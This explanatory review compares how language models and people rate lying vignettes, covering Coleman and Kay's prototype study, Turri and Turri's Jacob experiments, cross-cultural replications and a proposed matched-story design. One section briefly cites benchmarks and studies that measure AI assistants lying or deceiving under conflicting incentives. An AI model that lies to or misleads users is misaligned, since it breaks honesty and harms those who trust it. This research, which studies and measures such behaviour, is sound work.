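# Comparing language-model and human ratings of lying and misleading statements

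## What the comparison asks

Since the early 1980s, linguists, psychologists and philosophers have studied the everyday concept of lying by giving people short stories and asking whether a character in them lied. Such a story is a lying vignette, and the reader's answer, either yes or no or a number on a scale, is a lie rating. Researchers can put the same stories and questions to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learns to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. Comparing the two sets of ratings shows how far a model applies the word "lie" to the same cases as people do. If the stories are well chosen, it also shows whether the same features of a story affect both sets of ratings.

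*The Truth about Lying*, by Turri and Turri, uses a story about a man called Jacob. Federal agents visit him looking for his friend Mary. Jacob thinks Mary is at her brother's house and, to deceive the agents, tells them she is at the grocery store. She is in fact at the grocery store. A reader can answer that Jacob lied, because he said something he believed was false in order to mislead. Other possible answers are that he didn't lie, because the agents now know where Mary is, or that he tried to lie and failed.

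People's verdicts depend heavily on the question. When Turri and Turri allowed only a yes or a no, 78% of readers said that Jacob had lied (or, when the question was reversed, that he had not told the truth). They then gave a nearly identical story to new readers with four descriptions to choose from, and 88% chose the one saying that Jacob tried to tell a lie but failed. Only 2 of 41 said that he had succeeded in lying. Researchers still dispute which result shows what people mean by "lying". Because a human verdict on a story holds only for a particular question and set of answers, a model being tested has to get the same ones.

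### Three features that can come apart

Three features influence the verdict on whether Jacob lied. Falsity means that the statement is false. Believed falsity means that the speaker thinks it is false, whether or not it is. Intent to deceive means that the speaker wants the hearer to believe something the speaker thinks is false. An ordinary lie has all three, but Jacob's statement has only the last two because it is true.

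Each feature can also occur alone. Falsity occurs alone in an honest mistake. In another version of the story, Jacob sincerely tells the agents that Mary is at her brother's, but he is wrong. Only 8% of Turri and Turri's readers accused him of lying. Believed falsity alone is rarer, but it would occur if a hostage read out a statement that she thought was false and hoped nobody would believe, and the statement happened to be true. Intent occurs alone if Jacob knows Mary is in his kitchen and tells the agents, "She often spends Fridays at her brother's." He knows the remark is true, but he hopes it will send them to the wrong house.

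That last case relies on a conversational implicature, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for something a speaker conveys without saying it and the hearer infers from context. The agents asked where Mary is now. They assume that Jacob's reply is relevant to their question, so they take him to mean that she is at her brother's today. A statement is misleading when it is literally true but the speaker uses it to imply something they believe is false.

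Most philosophers have held that misleading someone like this is not lying. Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer, in *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment*, tested this claim on four hundred people with fourteen vignettes and concluded that the traditional definition might be too narrow to capture the ordinary concept of lying. Misleading statements are therefore a likely place for a model's ratings to differ from people's, since the model could have learned the distinction from philosophical writing, while ordinary readers apply it less strictly.

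### Definition or prototype

Two accounts of word meaning make different predictions about such cases. On the older account, a word is defined by a list of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The definition of lying that Turri and Turri describe as standard in philosophy and social science requires that the speaker thinks the statement is false and makes it in order to deceive. Some theorists also require that the statement be false. Under either definition, lying is all or nothing, so a statement that fails one condition is no more a lie than a statement that fails all of them.

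A prototype is a best example of a concept, and other cases resemble it to varying degrees. For instance, people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Geeraerts (1989) traces prototype theory to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's research in the mid-1970s on the internal structure of categories. Coleman and Kay (1981) applied it to the English verb "lie" in *Prototype semantics*. Hellog (2016), a Japanese blog on the history of English, quotes their summary, which ranks the speaker's belief that the statement is false as most important, intent to deceive second and actual falsity last.

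The table compares the predictions. In the prototype column, believed falsity adds three points to a rating, intent adds two, and falsity adds one. These numbers are invented for illustration, and only their order comes from Coleman and Kay.

| Case | Features present | Two-condition definition | Definition that adds falsity | Prototype (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lie | All three | Lie | Lie | 6 |
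| Jacob accidentally tells the truth | Believed falsity, intent | Lie | Not a lie | 5 |
| The hostage's statement | Believed falsity | Not a lie | Not a lie | 3 |
| The remark about Fridays | Intent | Not a lie | Not a lie | 2 |
| Jacob's honest mistake | Falsity | Not a lie | Not a lie | 1 |

If people apply a definition, they should disagree about a case only when someone has misread the story or their definitions differ, and ratings should cluster at the two ends of the scale. If they compare cases with a prototype, some hesitation comes from the concept itself, and cases with only one or two of the prototype's features should get middling ratings and the most disagreement.

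A mean rating does not show how much readers agree. A mean of 5 on a seven-point scale can come from readers who all choose 5, or from a majority at 7 and a minority near 1. When Turri and Turri repeated their yes-or-no experiment with a seven-point scale, the mean for Jacob's accidentally true statement was 5.59, but the most common answer was 7. Many readers evidently considered the statement a clear lie, without the slight doubt that the mean suggests. A model that answered 5.59 every time would match the mean but resemble hardly any of the individual readers.

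### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Published work on language models and lying covers several different tasks, and little can be inferred about one from results on another without further argument. In lie rating, the reader is told what the speaker said, what the speaker believed and what was true, and decides whether the speaker lied. Because the reader doesn't have to work out these facts, the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a lie.

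Rating how wrong the act was is a separate task, because people can recognize a lie and still think it kind, or even a duty. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro stories about deception that a psychologist had already used with people. In one, a doctor wants a dying woman to believe that her son is well, though he has died in an accident. The models rated whether deceiving her would be forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Over nine versions of the stories, GPT-4's average answers correlated with people's at 0.96 and Gemini Pro's at 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But the doctor says nothing in the story, so it contains no statement to rate as a lie.

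These results are still indirect evidence, mainly about the form that agreement takes. GPT-4 gave the same answer on every run in six of the nine cases, while between 10% and 40% of the human answers differed from the expected one. This is the correct-answer effect, a model's tendency to give almost the same answer every time where people disagree. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes another way a high correlation can overstate a model's agreement with people. The predictions of two older OpenAI models correlated highly with the average moral ratings of 940 people, yet differed clearly from them in 52 of 60 situations.

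*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) uses scenarios that come closer to lying. A shop clerk either misrepresents what the product is, or describes it truthfully but falsely promises reward points. The researchers had a model answer as 202 invented people and collected 3,232 judgments. They asked whether the customer had consented and how much the deception mattered to them, but not whether the clerk had lied.

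Lie detection uses real testimony, and the judge does not know which speakers are honest. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran twelve studies with a small Google model, gemini-1.5-flash, using over 19,000 simulated participants according to Michigan State University (2025). The model was most accurate, at 57.7%, on truths and lies about feelings towards friends. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) covers eight models and 4,800 judgments. Models that reason in writing before they answer were less inclined than other models to judge statements honest, but still more inclined than people. A model could do badly at lie detection and still rate vignettes much as people do, because a vignette states what the speaker believes, which a lie detector has to guess.

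*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a study of lie detection, found that models tend to treat factual accuracy as a proxy for honesty. If they did the same with vignettes, they would give falsity too much weight, judging that Jacob didn't lie when he is right by accident and that he lied when he is honestly mistaken. The comparison can look for this pattern, but the inference is weak because the texts in that study gave the models no reliable way to work out what the writer intended, so plausibility was one of the few cues they had.

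Measuring whether a model itself lies is a separate task. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares a model's statement, S, with its belief, B, which the researchers infer from answers that stay consistent across questions. It counts S as a lie if S differs from B and is made with the aim of getting the receiver to believe S. The score measures how the model behaves, which may not match how it judges lying. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, stress that people who can recognize a misleading utterance don't always manage to produce an appropriate one themselves, so they treat a model's competence as listener and as speaker separately. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, asks whether people apply the concept of lying to artificial agents. This question is easily confused with the others, but it changes only the speaker in the story, and humans still do the judging.

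### Weighing features or recalling verdicts

Distinguishing lie rating from related tasks leaves two questions. The first is whether a model weighs the features as people do. The second is whether agreement between its ratings and theirs comes from a grasp of the concept or from recall of known verdicts.

A feature weight is how much a rating changes, on average, when one feature is present rather than absent. Ordinary lies and plain truths reveal almost nothing about the weights, because nearly any set of weights gives the right answer for them. The informative stories have some features but not others, and to rate them a model must keep the speaker's belief separate from the facts.

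Evidence on that ability is mixed. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which even advanced models often failed to acknowledge that a person can hold a false belief. But *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* cites an earlier comparison with 1,907 people, in which GPT-4 reached human level on tests of false belief. The format of the task may affect the results as much as the ability does, so neither result predicts how a model will rate Jacob.

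Intent raises a similar difficulty. Research on polite deceits in people and models goes back at least to *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022). In *TactfulToM* (2025), a later test of how well models understand white lies, DeepSeek-v3's comprehension score fell from 79% at the first level to 35% at the third. The models did well when a lie appeared as an explicit contradiction but struggled when they had to infer it from someone's motives. A vignette that states the speaker's aim removes this obstacle. If the reader has to infer the aim, a low rating could mean either that the model missed the intent or that it gave intent little weight.

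Even if a model's ratings agreed perfectly with people's, some could be memorized verdicts, which are answers the model reproduces from a published discussion or result without working them out from the story's facts. Many such verdicts are available. Turri and Turri open their article by quoting Augustine, who wrote around 395 that a man who says a true thing still lies if he thinks it false. Augustine's sentence describes Jacob's case and gives a verdict on it. The page on hellog gives Coleman and Kay's ranking of the features in a single English sentence. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a particular model trained on a particular page, so agreement on famous stories is ambiguous until the model has also rated new ones.

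### How much direct evidence exists

About sixteen searches of preprint servers, the medical database PubMed and the open web in October 2026 found no study that collects lie ratings from language models on vignettes of this kind. The searches relied on titles and excerpts and excluded news, so such a study may well exist under an unexpected title.

The closest existing comparison is a check on automated judges in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026). Two people labelled 60 items built around AI dialogues, then resolved their disagreements to give each item one consensus label. Candidate judge models graded the same items three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 agreed with the consensus 92.8% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers fixed the grading prompt before anyone labelled the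 second half of the items, and agreement remained high on that half.

So at least one recent model can label lies much as two careful annotators do. But the consensus label removes the disagreement that a study of borderline cases needs. The figure also comes from a judge model that had to pass an agreement test, and only two of the candidates, GPT-5.1 and Claude-Haiku-4.5, passed.

In *Did you lie?* (2026), a judge model reads transcripts and rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is that an AI assistant lied. This is different from a lie rating, though the two look similar. The prompt defines a lie as a statement the assistant believes is false when it makes it, even if the statement happens to be true. That definition already determines the answer in Jacob's case. It also doesn't require intent to deceive, which *The MASK Benchmark* does. The ratings can therefore show how well a model applies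 a definition it is given, but not which features it would weigh without one.

The closest result for misleading statements comes from *Machine Bullshit* (2025), whose categories include paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. The study had 300 participants, ten per scenario, and 92% of their individual answers on paltering agreed with the AI judge. Participants read the judge's reasoning before they answered, so the figure measures how acceptable they found that reasoning. A comparison of lie ratings needs human raters who have not seen the model's output.

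## Choosing the human data: Coleman and Kay's eight stories

The best-known human data on lying vignettes come from Coleman and Kay's study of the English verb "lie". They wanted to show that abstract words have prototypes, as words like "bird" do. Their 1981 article gives anyone testing a language model eight stories, a scoring method and a set of results, and other researchers have since repeated the study in eight more languages. But Coleman and Kay wrote the stories to support a theory of word meaning, and the stories have weaknesses as a benchmark that mattered less for that purpose.

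### From a verdict to a score

Coleman and Kay start from three features: falsity, believed falsity and intent to deceive. Each is either present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and they wrote one story for each. In their conclusion, which hellog quotes, they also call believed falsity "intent to speak falsely", but the stories vary the speaker's belief.

*A Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Conception of Lie* (Adha, 2023) reprints the stories and describes the sample. Coleman and Kay recruited 71 native speakers of American English at a university in California and analysed the answers of 67. They excluded readers who got story 1 or story 2 wrong, because story 1 has all three features and story 2 has none, which makes both answers obvious.

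After each story, readers chose "a lie", "not a lie" or "I can't say". They then said whether they were very sure, fairly sure or not too sure that most other people would agree. The two answers combine into one score.

| Verdict | Very sure | Fairly sure | Not too sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lie | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Can't say | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Not a lie | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The second question is about other people's opinions. A reader who has no doubt that a character lied still scores 5 if she expects others to disagree. The scores are therefore not interchangeable with answers on an ordinary seven-point scale, such as the one Turri and Turri used for Jacob. To compare a model's scores with Coleman and Kay's, researchers have to give it both questions.

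### The stories and their order

The table paraphrases the stories and ranks them by the English-speaking readers' mean scores, with rank 1 the most lie-like. It also gives the means from Adha's Indonesian replication, which used adapted versions of the stories.

| Story | What happens | Features present | English rank | Indonesian mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moe | Juliet was saving a cake for guests, and Moe has eaten it. She asks whether he did, and he says no. | Falsity, believed falsity, intent | 1 | 6.89 |
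| 2. John | Someone treads on Dick's golf ball. Dick asks John if he did it, and John truthfully names the culprit. | None | 8 | 1.24 |
| 3. Pigfat | Pigfat is off to play pool, which his mother dislikes. When she asks where he is going, he says he is going by the candy store. He thinks it is on his way, but it has moved. | Falsity, intent | 5 | 5.05 |
| 4. Katerina | Katerina wants to avoid a test, so she tells her mother she is sick. To her surprise, she really is. | Believed falsity, intent | 2 | 3.27 |
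| 5. Schmallowitz | After a dismal dinner at his boss's house, Schmallowitz tells the hostess it was terrific. He is being polite and doesn't expect her to believe it. | Falsity, believed falsity | 3 | 5.25 |
| 6. Mary | Mary's new boyfriend asks if she has seen her ex this week. She replies that the ex has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him last night. | Intent | 6 | 3.22 |
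| 7. Nurse Braine | The nurse mixes up two charts and tells the doctor that a patient is due for the wrong operation. | Falsity | 7 | 4.59 |
| 8. Superfan | Superfan's boss warns him that he'll need a better excuse for missing work than his ticket to the big game. On the day, he calls in sick. His slight stomach ache turns out to be food poisoning. | Believed falsity | 4 | 1.63 |

Among the English-speaking readers, Katerina's story averaged above 5, Superfan's 4.61, and the nurse's below 3. Ranks are enough to check whether a model orders the stories as people did, but comparing the scores requires all eight means from the 1981 article.

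Like Jacob, Katerina accidentally tells the truth. Mary's answer is a misleading statement. The eight stories therefore include only one example of each kind of case on which a model seems most likely to disagree with people.

### How Coleman and Kay ranked the features

They first tested whether having more features made a story more of a lie. They compared each story with every other story that had all of its features and at least one more, which gave nineteen pairs. In every pair, most readers gave the higher score to the story with more features, and eighteen of the differences were statistically significant at the .01 level.

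This is good evidence that people treat lying as a matter of degree, though slightly weaker than a score of nineteen out of nineteen suggests. Thirteen of the pairs include story 1 or story 2. Coleman and Kay had already removed the readers who misjudged those two stories, which made the predicted difference easier to get. Only the other six pairs compare one borderline story with another.

To rank the features, Coleman and Kay compared pairs of stories in which each story has one feature that the other lacks. For example, Superfan has only believed falsity, and Mary has only intent. Each pair of features allows two such comparisons, because the third feature can be absent from both stories or present in both.

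- Believed falsity against intent: Superfan scores above Mary, and Schmallowitz above Pigfat.
- Believed falsity against falsity: Superfan scores above the nurse, and Katerina above Pigfat.
- Intent against falsity: Mary scores above the nurse, and Katerina above Schmallowitz.

All six comparisons fit Coleman and Kay's ranking of the features, which puts believed falsity first, intent second and falsity last. Superfan, who has only believed falsity, even outranks Pigfat, who has the other two features. The ranking gives only an order, so working out how much each feature adds takes a separate calculation.

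### One story per combination

The ranking is sound only if readers notice the features that Coleman and Kay put into each story and no others. Because each combination of features appears in only one story, we can't separate the effect of a feature from the effect of the plot.

In Pigfat's story, for example, his statement is false because the candy store has moved, but a reader is more likely to notice that he has avoided mentioning the pool hall. Some of Adha's Indonesian readers defended the character in their version by arguing that he had said he would pass the shop, not that he was going to it. They evidently thought the statement was true, although it was written to be false.

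Superfan's story matters more, because two of the six comparisons depend on it. It is meant to contain believed falsity without intent to deceive. Yet Superfan is giving his boss an excuse, and readers would naturally assume that he hopes the boss will accept it. One of Adha's Hungarian readers wrote that "the intention led him to lie". If the readers in California took the story the same way, its score of 4.61 reflects two features instead of one, and believed falsity looks more important than it is. Readers could also err in the other direction by thinking that Superfan half believed what he said, since he had a slight stomach ache when he got up.

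Readers also responded to things that aren't features. One of Coleman and Kay's participants commented that Mary could keep the date to herself because she and John weren't engaged. Others thought that "the seriousness of the relationship-type makes it a lie". Several Indonesian readers mentioned how dangerous the nurse's mistake was. If a model gave the nurse a high rating, the reason might be falsity or the danger, and this story alone wouldn't be enough to tell which.

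### Objections to the prototype itself

A more basic objection is that Coleman and Kay defined the wrong prototype, and using better stories would not resolve it. One critic argues that their definition fails even for clear lies and clear non-lies.

Someone telling a joke says something false, knows it is false and doesn't mean to deceive anyone. Schmallowitz's compliment has the same features, and English-speaking readers ranked it third. If only these features mattered, a joke should count as a lie to about the same degree. Chen, Hu and He (2013), whose work Adha reviews, gave American and Chinese readers nine stories, including one with a joke and one with a metaphor. The readers didn't consider either the joke or the metaphor much of a lie. Adha concludes that such cases don't belong in a questionnaire about lying, but they are worth keeping for testing a model, because a model that only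 counted features would get them wrong.

The list of features may also be incomplete. In Brazil, both the original adaptation of the study and its later replication found that the clearest lies were those that actually deceived the hearer. Coleman and Kay's prototype includes the attempt to deceive but not its success.

Sweetser (2012), in *The definition of lie*, argues instead that the meaning of "lie" depends on cultural models of how people exchange information. This would explain why a joke isn't a lie, since nobody takes it as information. It would also explain the comments on Mary. The readers who disagreed about her had different views of what she owed John when he asked, and no combination of the three features expresses that.

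Cultural expectations don't always change whether people call something a lie, though. Hardin (2010), who repeated the study in Ecuador, found that people there will give directions to a place they don't know to avoid seeming unhelpful. Ecuadorians consider this acceptable, but they still call it a lie. Researchers who take Sweetser's account seriously should therefore record both what the characters in a story expect of each other and whether readers are judging if the word "lie" applies or if the conduct is acceptable.

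### Replications in other languages

Adha repeated the study with speakers of four languages. The table shows those results alongside the English ones. The numbers in the last column refer to the stories above.

| Readers | Number analysed | Reported ranking of features | Stories from least to most lie-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67 | Believed falsity, intent, falsity | 2, 7, 6, 3, 8, 5, 4, 1 |
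| Hungarian | 110 | Believed falsity, intent, falsity | 2, 3, 7, 8, 6, 5, 4, 1 |
| Russian | 119 | Believed falsity, falsity, intent | 2, 8, 7, 3, 6, 5, 4, 1 |
| Indonesian | 102 | Falsity, intent, believed falsity | 2, 8, 6, 4, 7, 3, 5, 1 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 81 | Falsity, intent, believed falsity | 2, 8, 6, 5, 7, 4, 3, 1 |

The nurse's story divides the groups most clearly. Her honest mistake received an average rating of 2.47 from Hungarian readers, 4.59 from Indonesian readers and 5.44 from Chinese readers. By contrast, Superfan's story was rated lower in Chinese (2.57) and Indonesian (1.63) than in English (4.61). Adha suggests that Indonesian and Chinese readers may not consider the speaker's belief at all.

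Other researchers' replications also had mixed results. Arabic speakers in Mecca gave the same ranking as English speakers. Spanish speakers in Ecuador and Madrid also put believed falsity first, but put falsity second. In a small study, Japanese speakers put falsity first.

These rankings are not fully secure. Of the five groups in the table, only the English-speaking readers give the same answer in both comparisons for every pair of features. Among Hungarians, intent ranks above believed falsity when each occurs alone (story 6 is above story 8), but below it when the statement is also false (story 5 is above story 3). An earlier Hungarian replication ranked intent first, but Adha reanalysed its results and ranked believed falsity first. For Russian, intent ranks above falsity in both comparisons, yet Adha ranks falsity second.

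In some groups, a story with an additional feature scored lower. Pigfat's story has intent and falsity, and Mary's has only intent, but Hungarian and Russian readers rated Mary's as more of a lie, probably because Pigfat's plot is awkward. Chinese readers rated the compliment in story 5 as less of a lie than the nurse's mistake, although the compliment has believed falsity as well. They may have been more lenient because the compliment was polite.

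In the Indonesian means, all nineteen pairs that Coleman and Kay used to test for degrees of lying come out as predicted, though one by only 0.05. The Indonesian results therefore support the idea that lying is graded, even though they contradict the ranking of the features.

### Translation and wording

Part of the difference may come from the words used. An Indonesian dictionary that Adha cites defines *bohong*, the word in the questionnaire, as not in accordance with the actual thing, with no mention of what the speaker believes. The Japanese word *uso* can simply mean that what someone says isn't true, without suggesting that they did anything wrong. People rating statements with *bohong* or *uso* may therefore be accurately answering a slightly different question from people rating them with the English word *lie*.

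The stories also changed in translation. Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, first reported the Indonesian results and concluded that believed falsity might not be crucial to how Indonesians see lying. But the Indonesian version of Katerina's story leaves out that her illness surprised her. In Superfan's story, the boss now asks only for a strong reason, not for a better excuse than the game. Both changes make it harder to see that the speaker thinks the statement is false. One reader felt sorry for the Indonesian Superfan and reasoned that he had really been sick, so he hadn't lied.

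But wording can't explain everything. Other readers understood that he had prepared a false excuse and still cleared him because it came true. They seem to have judged the story by how it ended, while Coleman and Kay's design assumes that people judge the speaker at the moment of speaking. To measure how much each explanation contributes, someone would have to restore the missing details and ask new readers.

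The Indonesian data give another example of a mean that hides disagreement. Readers were mostly divided over the nurse rather than uncertain, as 54 said she lied, 38 said she didn't and only 10 couldn't say. The most common score was 7, but the mean was 4.59, and Adha treats means between 3.01 and 4.99 as a sign of uncertainty. For the other groups the table gives only an order, which shows even less about how far readers disagreed.

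The rule about stories 1 and 2 excluded 18 of 120 Indonesian readers, and the Chinese analysis kept 81 of at least 120. It makes sense to exclude careless readers, but excluding this many could also remove people who use the word differently.

### How verdicts changed in Brazil

Most replications change both the language and the date. Milan (2017), in *a compreensão do ato de fala de mentir*, kept the language the same. In 2015 she gave 89 Brazilians the questionnaire that Biondo had used in 1994. Three of the eight stories changed category, at least some of them from lie to not a lie. All three were borderline stories, and the ordinary lie and the plain truth kept their categories.

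This doesn't prove that the concept changed, because a different mix of participants could account for some of the difference. Milan found that the verdicts on two stories varied with age, and that most women judged one story not to be a lie while men were split. Schooling made no difference. Whatever the cause, the same questionnaire in the same country gave noticeably different results after 21 years, and the English scores are now 45 years old.

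Milan warns that her results can't be compared directly with Coleman and Kay's, because Biondo altered the stories when translating them. The confidence question also changed, from whether others would agree to how certain readers are of their own answer. In the original story, Juliet was saving the cake for "company", meaning guests, but the cake is for a company's employees in the Brazilian version and for colleagues in the Indonesian one.

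### When to reuse the old scores

The 1981 scores are good enough for a first trial in English. The model should get the original wording and both questions, and the trial should address a modest question, such as whether the model puts the stories in roughly the same order as the readers did. The scores are also the right data for testing whether a model reproduces Coleman and Kay's published result. If the model's order differs, the next step is to find which stories caused the difference. A matching order would be encouraging but weak evidence, because the stories were published with their features marked and the model may have seen them.

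For most other purposes, it is better to collect new ratings. The old scores can't show how people use the word "lie" today, and 67 people recruited at one university are not a good sample of English speakers. The scores also aren't comparable if a researcher rewrites a story, changes the answer scale or translates the questionnaire. A model tested in Indonesian should be compared with Indonesian speakers who rated the same Indonesian text. A study of disagreement requires every reader's verdict and confidence level, not only the means. To estimate how much each feature counts, researchers need several stories for each combination of features, with different relationships and stakes.

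It makes sense to include the original eight stories among the new ones. If today's readers rank them in the same order as readers did in 1981, the earlier research remains a useful guide. A different order would show that people's judgments have changed, so the researcher would know not to treat that change as a model error. The researcher should report human answers with and without the readers who fail stories 1 and 2, but should keep a model's failures on those stories in the results, because they are part of what the test is meant to find.

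## Adding stories in which belief and fact come apart

In ordinary lies and plain truths, the speaker is right about the facts, so these stories can't show whether a rater relies on falsity or on belief. Distinguishing the two requires stories in which the speaker is wrong, which are either honest mistakes or accidental truths. In an accidental truth, the speaker tries to deceive someone with a statement that happens to be true, as Jacob did.

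Coleman and Kay's stories include a false statement that the speaker believes, made by the nurse who mixes up the charts, and a true statement that the speaker believes is false, made by Katerina, who really is ill. But the two stories also have different plots, so a better design keeps the plot the same and changes only a word or two.

### One story in four versions

In this story, invented for illustration, Leo asks his cousin Priya if he can borrow her bicycle on Saturday. Priya would rather not lend it. She tells him, "The brakes are broken," and wants him to believe her. The versions of the story differ in whether she thinks the brakes are broken or fine, and in whether they are in fact broken or fine.

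| Priya thinks the brakes are | In fact they are | Case | Verdict based on falsity | Verdict based on belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | Broken | Plain truth | Not a lie | Not a lie |
| Broken | Fine | Honest mistake | Lie | Not a lie |
| Fine | Broken | Accidental truth | Not a lie | Lie |
| Fine | Fine | Ordinary lie | Lie | Lie |

A rater who judges lying by whether the statement is false and one who judges it by whether the speaker believes it is false will agree about the first and last versions and disagree about the middle two. Identifying a rater's rule requires both middle versions. Someone who thinks a lie must be both false and believed false will say that Priya lied in neither of them, and someone who thinks either condition is enough will say that she lied in both.

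Priya's words, her reluctance and her wish to be believed are the same in all four versions, but she intends to deceive Leo only in the last two. Wanting him to believe that the brakes are broken is an intent to deceive only if she thinks they are fine. Comparing the ordinary lie with the accidental truth changes only whether her statement is true, as does comparing the honest mistake with the plain truth. Any comparison that changes Priya's belief also changes her intent, so a difference in ratings could come from either.

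Separating belief from intent requires a different plot. Priya could say something she thinks is false without wanting anyone to believe it, like the hostage reading a statement. Or she could tell the truth because she knows Leo distrusts her and will conclude the opposite. But these plots add coercion or a reputation for dishonesty, which may also affect the verdict.

### Turri and Turri's three experiments

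Besides criticizing the unmatched plots, Turri and Turri objected that Coleman and Kay's participants knew what the study was about, and that nothing guarded against order effects or people's tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests. Turri and Turri ran their own experiments online with US residents, each of whom read a single story about Jacob.

The first experiment had 170 readers and varied only Jacob's answer to the agents. Some readers answered "Did Jacob lie about Mary's location?" and others answered whether he told the truth, but the choice of question did not affect the results. When Jacob accidentally told the truth, 78% said he had lied or had not told the truth, compared with 8% when he was honestly mistaken. On a seven-point scale, 149 new readers gave the accidental truth an average of 5.59 and the honest mistake 2.53.

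These results suggest that belief and intent together matter far more than falsity. But Turri and Turri suspected that the yes-or-no question was partly responsible for the results. Answering "no" can seem to excuse Jacob, or to overlook that he thought he was lying. Some readers might therefore have answered "yes" to acknowledge his point of view or express disapproval, without thinking he had actually lied.

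In the second experiment, 167 people read one of four shorter stories with the same combinations of truth and belief as Priya's. They chose one of four answers about whether Jacob tried to tell the truth or a lie and whether he succeeded. For the honest mistake, 88% said that he tried to tell the truth but failed. For the accidental truth, 88% said that he tried to lie but failed, and 5% said that he tried to lie and succeeded. The short stories don't state Jacob's aim, but readers inferred it easily. In the accidental-truth version, their average agreement that he intended to deceive the agents was 6.63 out of 7.

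The phrase "failed to tell a lie" is ambiguous, because a lie that deceives nobody has failed in one sense but is still a lie. The third experiment therefore gave its 80 readers two new answers to choose from. One was that Jacob tried to lie and actually did, and the other was that he tried to lie but "only thinks he lied". The first answer was chosen by 36 of 40 readers when Jacob's statement was false and by 4 of 40 when it was true. Turri and Turri concluded that a statement has to be false to be a lie.

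However, the fall from 78% to 5% or 10% doesn't measure the effect of the answer options alone, because the shorter story also leaves out Jacob's concern for Mary and her arrest at the end. The third experiment also drew readers' attention to the truth of his statement by having them mark it as objectively true or false just before they judged whether he lied.

### The reply from Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann

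Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann offered another explanation in *Lying despite telling the truth* (2016). If lying depends only on what the speaker believes, Jacob can't try to lie and fail once he has made the statement. Readers who understand lying this way would find the new answers puzzling and look for a sensible interpretation, the obvious one being that the question asks whether Jacob managed to say something false. They would then take "failed to tell a lie" to mean that his statement was true.

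To test this, they repeated Turri and Turri's second and third experiments with answers that both said the statement was true. Readers could say that Jacob lied "although what he said turned out to be true" or that he failed to lie "because what he said turned out to be true". Readers could therefore acknowledge that the statement was true without choosing the second answer. In the version based on the second experiment, 72% said that Jacob lied, and in the version based on the third, 81% did.

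In a story from another of their experiments, a man makes a promise and tries to keep it, but fails. Most readers chose the answer that he had tried to make a promise but failed to, although he clearly had made one. This is good evidence that people use answers of this form to describe how a story turned out. Weissman and Terkourafi (2018), in *Are false implicatures lies?*, agreed with the reply that Turri and Turri's experiments had steered readers towards a particular answer.

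### Five more experiments

Turri and Turri responded with five new experiments in *Lying, Fast and Slow*. One of them isolates the effect of the answer options, which the earlier work did not do. In it, 169 readers saw a story about Karen, whose neighbour asks whether her children swam in his pool while he was away. Karen thinks they did, but she says they didn't. Some readers chose between "Karen lied" and "Karen didn't lie". Others chose between contrast options, which separate what Karen thinks from what happened. One option said that Karen thinks she lied and really did, and the other said that she thinks she lied but "did not actually lie".

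When Karen's statement was false, 95% of readers said she lied, whichever answer options they were given. When it was true, 67% said she lied with the plain options and 26% with the contrast options. The story was the same with both sets of options, so the options account for the 41-percentage-point difference.

The plain answers also show an effect of falsity that doesn't depend on the disputed wording. When Karen's statement was false, 95% of people said that she lied, compared with 67% when it was true. Two of the other experiments had similar results. Among 47 people answering as fast as they could, 90% called false statements lies and 59% called true ones lies. Among 125 people who had to think for at least thirty seconds, the figures were 94% and 58%. So most people call an accidentally true statement a lie, but substantially more do so when a matching statement is false.

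The other evidence in the paper is weaker. Readers in the speed test took about 1.5 seconds to judge true statements and 1.3 seconds to judge false ones, but a story in which belief and fact conflict may simply take longer to work out. In another experiment, readers learned that a woman was lying about a colleague's location and concluded that her statement was false. This would be a reasonable guess even if lies could be true, because people who try to say something false usually succeed.

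The last experiment asked 103 people to describe a deceptive statement in one word. Among those who read the false version, 58% used "lie" or a related word, compared with 20% of those who read the true version. However, someone who chose a word such as "deceptive" for the true statement may still have considered it a lie. The story also made explicit whether the statement was true, which may have influenced the words people chose.

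### What remains disputed

Both sides have found that most people call an accidental truth a lie when they answer a plain question. Turri and Turri think this share is too high because readers adopt the speaker's point of view. Wiegmann and his co-authors think the share is too low when readers are given the contrast options, because readers misunderstand those options.

Later experiments with Karen's story favour the second explanation. About 73% of readers said that Karen lied, whether or not they were told to answer from their own perspective and consider all the facts. The experimenters also gave people the contrast options and then asked them to classify their answers. Of those who had chosen "did not actually lie", 58% classified their answer as "Karen did lie". The contrast options therefore don't reliably measure how many people think she didn't lie.

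It is still unclear why falsity affects the plain answers. Turri and Turri discuss four possibilities. Falsity may belong to the prototype of a lie without being necessary. It may be necessary, with perspective-taking and moral disapproval hiding this. It may be irrelevant, and only seem to matter because of how researchers ask the question. Or people may have several concepts of lying and switch between them.

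Turri and Turri tentatively prefer the prototype account, but they admit that it is hard to distinguish from the idea of several concepts. Both fit the plain answers well. When each person judges only one story, a rate of 67% could come from a population with one graded concept or from two groups with different definitions. Some people also seem unsure which question they are answering. Turri and Turri quote a participant in Strichartz and Burton's 1990 study who said, "I could have answered some of those stories the other way."

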